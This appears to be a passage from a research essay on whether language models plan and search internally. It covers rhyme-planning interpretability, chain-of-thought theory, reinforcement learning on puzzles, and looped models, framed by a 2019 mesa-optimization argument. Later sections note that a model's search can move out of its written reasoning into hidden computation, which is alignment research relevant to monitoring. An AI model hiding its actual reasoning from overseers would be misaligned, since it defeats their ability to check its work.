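The best evidence for planning across a whole line comes from a closed model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the newline token, before the model began the second line.

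The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which contributed to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they tested steering the planned word at different positions, it affected the ending only at the newline. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the resulting lines ended with the injected word. A line that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

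In these cases Claude meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and it plans further ahead than the Qwen-3 models usually do. It is uncertain how often Claude plans like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, although their method may have missed some. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and present their examples as existence proofs.

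### Does planning begin at one billion parameters or fourteen?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in much smaller models. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the difference between the average activations for first lines ending in one rhyme and for those ending in the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a first line. After a line ending in "brick", a Gemma model that would have written "enduring every trick" now favoured "enduring sun and rain".

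Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme by removing the first line and the final word, then letting the model complete what remained. In all 23 models, the completion had the original rhyme more often than chance. A similar intervention on questions changed the answer and the choice between "a" and "an" before it. They conclude that planning is present from one billion parameters, though weaker in small models.

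The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is partly about how much planning is enough. A model can beat chance in the completion test without planning reliably. The test also counts both preparation across the whole line and preparation just before the rhyme, such as "golden" before "light". In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Most of the evidence concerns a rhyming sound, not a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet specifically towards "light" or "night", the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

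Steering on the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Rhyme information that a model uses from the newline is better evidence of preparation, because a newline has no sound. Changing the activations on a word such as "brick" may make the model treat the line as if it ended in "-ain", which could change the later rhyme without any plan for a future word.

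Larger models don't necessarily use the newline. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), every Qwen-3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion relies on the last word throughout the second line. The newline contains information that could support a plan, but these models don't use it. If Gemma 2 uses the newline at 9 billion parameters and Llama-3 doesn't at 70 billion, the number of parameters can't be the deciding factor.

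In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) applied the methods used on Claude to two even smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma example, injecting a feature for "around" raised the word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at the prompt's final token. A July 2026 correction adds that the newline has no causal effect in either model. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, these results show how the models choose the next word rather than how they plan a later one.

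Jacopin hypothesizes that depth matters more than the number of parameters. Candidate rhymes appear in the middle layers of both models. They persist to the output in Gemma, which has 26 layers, but fade before the last layer in Llama, which has 16. The comparison covers only two models, which also differ in training data and architecture.

### Size and training data

Among the Qwen-3 models, planning clearly increases with size. This supports the 2019 claim that capacity favours runtime optimization, at least if capacity means parameters and planning a word ahead counts as optimization. But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because a larger model in the same family usually has more layers as well as wider ones, and developers often change the training data or method too.

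Other results from Hanna and Ameisen show that training matters even when size stays the same. Base models, which had received only the initial training on text, did slightly better than instruction-tuned models at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing between "is" and "are". They attribute this to the data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasizes. In Spanish, which they suspect Qwen-3 handles less well than English and Chinese, no model's recall of the feminine article "la" exceeded 0.6, and few planning features were active.

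The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models already contain a usable route from noun to article. These partial mechanisms also suggest that there is no simple capacity threshold below which a model can't represent planning. The models may not activate the route reliably because other uses of the same parameters reduce the loss more.

### Separate mechanisms instead of one planner

Hanna and Ameisen think that language models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks. On their account, a model learns a mechanism sooner if the task is common and doing it well substantially reduces the training loss. A small model may have room for only the most useful mechanisms.

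A rough calculation shows how large the differences could be. If 23% of nouns take "an" and a model has no other information, its average loss on the article is

−0.23 log₂ 0.23 − 0.77 log₂ 0.77 ≈ 0.78 bits

Perfect planning would remove this loss. Suppose such a choice occurs once every 200 tokens, while a couplet occurs once every 100,000 tokens and planning it saves 5 bits. Planning articles then saves an average of 0.0039 bits per token, nearly 80 times the 0.00005 saved by planning couplets. Couplets probably also require a more complicated mechanism.

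The circuits support this account. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little to planning answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen did find a common pattern across tasks, in which features for a future word activate others that adjust the text before it. The future-word features are reusable, since the "accountant" feature appears to represent the word in general and not only as a plan. But the features that adjust the earlier text depend on the task, because choosing an article and leading up to a rhyme require different adjustments.

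This is a problem for the 2019 argument from varied environments, which depends on a single optimizer working across many situations. If each kind of task needs its own planning mechanism, more variety also means more mechanisms to build, so variety doesn't necessarily make planning more worthwhile. Language models learn from extremely varied text, much of it written by people who plan what they write, yet the models studied so far seem to have acquired a collection of narrow mechanisms.

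The form of training may also limit planning. In ordinary language-model training, the model always receives the correct preceding text. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", the loss rises at that token, but the next input still contains "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's suggestion that this reduces the pressure to plan. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to create more pressure, but they didn't test this.

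### A planned word and a compared one

Most of these mechanisms fall well short of search. To output "an", a model needs only one likely noun and a learned association between that noun and its article. It doesn't have to evaluate another noun or compare the sentences each would produce. Backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense therefore doesn't imply mesa-optimization on the strict reading.

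Claude comes closer, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time and suppressing one led the model to use the other. But nobody has shown that the model worked out what line each word would allow and chose the better one. The rhyme and the earlier mention of a carrot could instead have activated "rabbit" more strongly. Nobody has traced how Claude settles on one ending, as researchers did for the Sokoban network's choice between competing routes.

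Claude usually wrote towards "green" when it was injected as the planned word, even though it doesn't rhyme with most first lines. This gives some reason to doubt that Claude checks its planned word against the requirement to rhyme. By contrast, the Sokoban agent often didn't make an injected move that would have trapped a box. But the injection in Claude may have been too strong for any check to overcome. The 30% of poems in which it failed could help settle this, because if Claude does check for rhyme, injections should fail more often with non-rhyming words than with rhyming ones, but Lindsey and colleagues give examples only of the successes.

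## Reasoning models: written steps as memory and computation

A language model that plans a rhyme inside its forward passes has a fixed number of layers at each token. Reasoning models can do much more computation by writing intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, because each forward pass takes the earlier tokens as input. Developers train them to do this mainly through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

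Suppose a model is given a list of 200 swaps of five cups and has to output their final order. To answer immediately, it has to combine all 200 swaps in one pass. If it writes down the order after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to an order it can read.

Writing out steps lets a model do more computation in sequence, because information otherwise moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 5 can read what layer 4 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 30 computed there. A written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom of the next pass. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 32,000 layers in sequence.

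### What a fixed number of layers can compute

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from an earlier result that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if they write no intermediate steps. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1.

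Dividing small whole numbers is within this limit, since seven layers can do it for inputs of any length. Directed graph connectivity is probably beyond it. The input lists one-way connections between n points, and the task is to decide whether a path leads from one given point to another. No fixed number of layers can do this for every n unless TC⁰ contains much harder problems than theorists believe, a possibility nobody has ruled out.

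The benefit of written steps depends on how their number, t(n), grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT stands for "chain of thought", and CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve with roughly the stated number of steps and amount of memory, respectively. The proof of the first part uses a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine and looks up what the machine stored earlier through attention.

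| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All problems that need only a fixed number of internal states, such as tracking the cups |
| About n² | Directed graph connectivity as well |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

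A logarithmic number of tokens adds little because it allows only a polynomial number of different texts, all of which a constant-depth circuit can check in parallel.

These theorems concern what a model can represent with some setting of its parameters, not whether training finds that setting. The constructions also use idealized attention and a slightly unusual form of layer normalization. A real model might fail at connectivity even with n² tokens, and one that answers immediately might succeed on every graph it is likely to be given.

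### What a few more layers add

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can also solve connectivity without writing anything, provided its depth grows with log n. Their method doubles the length of the paths it covers in each round. If B_ℓ(i, j) means that a path of at most 2^ℓ connections leads from i to j, then

B_ℓ₊₁(i, j) holds if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) both hold for some k

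In the earlier maze example, a search that spreads by one junction per round needs 2,000 rounds to cover the route. A search that doubles its reach each round needs only 11, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The full procedure takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so a 32-layer transformer could handle 128.

However, the method needs n³ blank positions in the input to hold intermediate results, which is about two million for 128 points and eight billion for 2,000. It also determines only whether a path exists, not which way to go. A plain network might therefore do a long search without thousands of layers, but it would need an enormous amount of parallel computation.

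Merrill and Sabharwal also tested what training finds. They trained transformers to track shuffles of five objects and measured the longest sequence n on which a network stayed at least 95% accurate. For networks of depth d, the best results followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Adding about five layers therefore doubled the number of shuffles a network could track, and by this formula 24 layers can track about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven shuffles. The formula is based on the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run may track fewer.

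### Training on written searches

A model that can represent a search won't necessarily learn one from text, which mostly records finished solutions. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model on the searches themselves. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 74, 24, 36 and 44 can reach a target of 18 with (74 − 44) − (36 − 24).

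"Stream of Search" used 12 hand-written search strategies to generate 500,000 searches, written out as text that included every partial solution, every return to an earlier one and every check against the target. Only 57% of the searches succeeded. A transformer with 250 million parameters trained on this text, and an identical one trained on 500,000 optimal solutions without the search steps.

The transformer trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the other transformer, even though it had seen fewer correct solutions. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of exploring alternatives, because a model that writes out a search also runs many more forward passes.

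The trained model didn't closely follow any one of the 12 strategies. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further to produce correct solutions, which raised its accuracy by five or six percentage points. It then solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles on which the original searches had failed, but only about 4% of those that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The strategies it had learned from could therefore probably have solved most of the newly solved puzzles.

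### Whether reinforcement learning creates search or amplifies it

Reasoning models usually learn from rewards for correct final answers, which leaves open where their searching comes from. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two language models of similar size on the number puzzle Countdown. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

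Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits explained Qwen's greater improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on example solutions that showed them. After training on examples of backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers.

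In a control, they replaced the reasoning with placeholder tokens of the same length, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. This agrees with the theory, in which blank tokens add parallel computation but don't carry results back from the top layer to the bottom. But the placeholders also gave Llama no examples of backtracking, so the control can't separate the two explanations.

The difference between the models is an example of the reachability problem. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful attempts, so it has almost nothing to strengthen when a model almost never backtracks. Backtracking was still limited in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone doesn't remove the problem. Pretraining data can help, since Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages filtered to emphasize these habits. People's written reasoning can thus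 supply the beginnings of a search without the model having to represent how people think.

Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), argue that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce. Their main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models they came from did better with many. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

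pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 92% over 256 attempts. Raising p from 1% to 60% would be a huge practical improvement without any new ability.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in the text this kind of improvement arises. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.00% to 19.32% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

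The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But none of the fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried for inserting such words reproduced the benefit of the later substitutions. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the model when to change course, as well as a habit of writing words like "Wait". The trained model had to read the whole text at every step to supply the substituted tokens, so the 4% figure may understate the change.

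With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Some of these solutions may not have involved good reasoning, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

In chess, the alternatives a model considers are easier to see. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then taught the models to write several possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning that rewarded them only for solving whole puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability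 into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

The researchers compared the written continuations of two models over training and found that the search became broader but hardly deeper. The models proposed better moves and more often chose the best one they had considered, but they still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves. Reinforcement learning thus made the models better at comparing options, although the researchers had supplied the format for the comparison.

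In theory, training can also produce search when the only reward comes at the end. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a search algorithm can emerge in a transformer agent trained this way. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why reinforcement learning may work better than imitation. A model that sees only correct paths never reaches a dead end, so it doesn't learn how to leave one. Imitation can still teach backtracking if the examples come from a model that has learned it.

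The experiments on language models are better explained by reinforcement learning amplifying existing abilities than by it creating new ones, but they cover small models, and the result depends on what each model had already learned. In a controlled study with synthetic problems, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that adding an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning improved performance on hard, unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone.

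### Looping instead of writing

A model can also gain computation by repeating layers before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a language model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. It computes

e = P(x),  sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),  output = C(sᵣ)

where P is two layers that process the input x, R is four layers that run r times, and C is two layers that predict the next token. The state s starts as random numbers. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Each loop receives e again, much as each step of gradient descent needs the data again.

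Extra loops helped much more on some tasks than on others. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions where guessing scores 25%, and on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling facts.

| Loops | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.95% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 32.50% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 34.38% | 93.6% |
| 32 | 38.23% | 93.5% |

Huginn also wrote out its steps on school mathematics problems, and it solved none of them with one loop and 42% with 32. The one-loop score exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model trained with about 32 loops on average and rarely with so few. A fairer comparison is with a network of the same shape that Geiping and colleagues trained to use its middle layers only once. After training on the same amount of text, that network solved 2.2% of the problems and the looped model 10.2%. The two had the same number of parameters,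 but training the looped model took far more computation.

Huginn also benefited from more loops when its input contained more examples. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 loops with one example, and 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. This suggests that the extra computation helps the model use its context, although the experiment doesn't show what algorithm the model runs.

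A network that can loop doesn't always learn to use its loops. In one failed training run, the network learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop, and 32 loops gave predictions of the same average quality as one. Changing the normalization and lowering the learning rate fixed this. The parameters could represent a useful loop in both runs, so the first run failed because training didn't reach one, not because the network lacked capacity.

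*SanSi* (2026) tests a looped model on puzzles that need an exact number of dependent steps. An ordinary model with three times as many parameters reliably handled only three steps. With much longer training it reached five, but on one of the two kinds of puzzle it still scored at chance (51.5%) when the puzzle needed more steps than those in training, while the looped model scored 72.6%. Running the looped model for more than its eight trained loops didn't help.

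Other looped models have similar limits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro, a family of models trained with up to four loops, generally improves up to the fourth loop and then gets worse. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) cites evidence that extra loops can overwrite correct predictions. More running time helps only if training has produced a procedure that still works when run for that long.

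It is also unclear whether any of these models search between tokens. Geiping and colleagues hoped that a loop would let a model explore several directions at once, but a model could score higher without doing so. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried to decode intermediate results from Huginn's loops on arithmetic questions, and found that what could be decoded varied sharply with the layer and the decoding method. Evidence like that from Sokoban, where researchers observed competition between two routes and then removed it, would be much more convincing.

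### Is written search mesa-optimization?

The Countdown models come close to the strict definition. They write several options, work out the result of each and compare it with a target. The target is part of the input, and the 2024 model also beat its counterpart on targets absent from training. The same weights can therefore pursue many goals, unlike those of the regression networks.

The developers wanted their models to search, and some developers supplied the format. This doesn't matter under the 2019 definition, but it makes these experiments weaker evidence that search emerges without encouragement.

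The optimizer here is also larger than the network. A single forward pass only chooses a token, and the search happens over many passes, each of which takes the text so far as input. Ordinary code adds each token to that text but doesn't compare options, unlike the code that chose moves for the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. It therefore seems reasonable to count the whole process as the trained model's own search.

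A stronger reason for doubt is that the rule for choosing between options may not appear in the text. In one example from *Stream of Search*, the program has to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. It first follows up 74 − 44 = 30 and leaves 74 − 24 = 50 until later. The reason is a score that measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target:

|18 − (24 + 36 + 30)| = 72  and  |18 − (36 + 44 + 50)| = 112

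The training text spells out only the final check against the target and includes neither score. A model trained on this text might compute something similar to the scores in its forward passes, or it might learn which kinds of step usually come first.

Even explicit checks can disappear from a model's written reasoning during training. Early in the 2025 Countdown training, Qwen evaluated its attempts in writing, noting for example that a result was too high. Later it wrote one attempt after another, with no evaluation, until it reached the right one. It must still have detected the right solution somehow, so part of the search had probably moved from the text into the forward passes.

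The written steps might also have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that suppressing reflective words such as "Wait" shortens answers without reducing their accuracy. Their own result with "Alright" shows that a word can improve an answer without stating any step of the reasoning. Some written tokens may therefore cue the model into a more careful style, and a passage that looks like a comparison of options might do the same.

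But what a model writes does affect what it computes. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the tokens, the base model's later reasoning and accuracy changed too. The theorems also imply that if a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, a model that solves it reliably has to pass intermediate results through the text. Those results need not be in a form that people would read correctly, and on easier problems the model may settle on its answer before writing anything.

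### State and time in the 2019 argument

Written steps closely fit the 2019 argument for state, because a model can save intermediate results in them. But each token holds very little. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits, while the state Huginn passes between loops has 5,280 numbers at every position. Text stays available after the model has moved on, so the model can easily return to an abandoned option, whereas a loop overwrites its state unless the model has learned to keep part of it.

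Both methods make computation time adjustable, but with different overheads. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each extra loop adds the delay of another pass through the repeated layers, and in standard implementations the memory for attention grows in proportion to the number of loops. Ouro has a component that learns when to stop looping. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that this component's training signal is how much one more loop would improve the prediction.

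Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers imposes no such penalty on written steps, apart from a limit on their total length. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens during this training. The 2019 argument predicts this growth when extra computation is useful and not penalized, although longer answers can also contain repetition.

A length limit can still rule out some searches. Gandhi and colleagues used only four numbers in their 2024 Countdown puzzles because a search with five could take 60,000 tokens, and their model's context window held only 4,096. They then trained the model further by two methods, one with a reward that depended on both correctness and length, and one that selected only for correctness. Both resulting models visited fewer partial solutions before finding a correct one. Training can therefore shorten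 a written search without an explicit time penalty, if trying better options first also makes success more likely.
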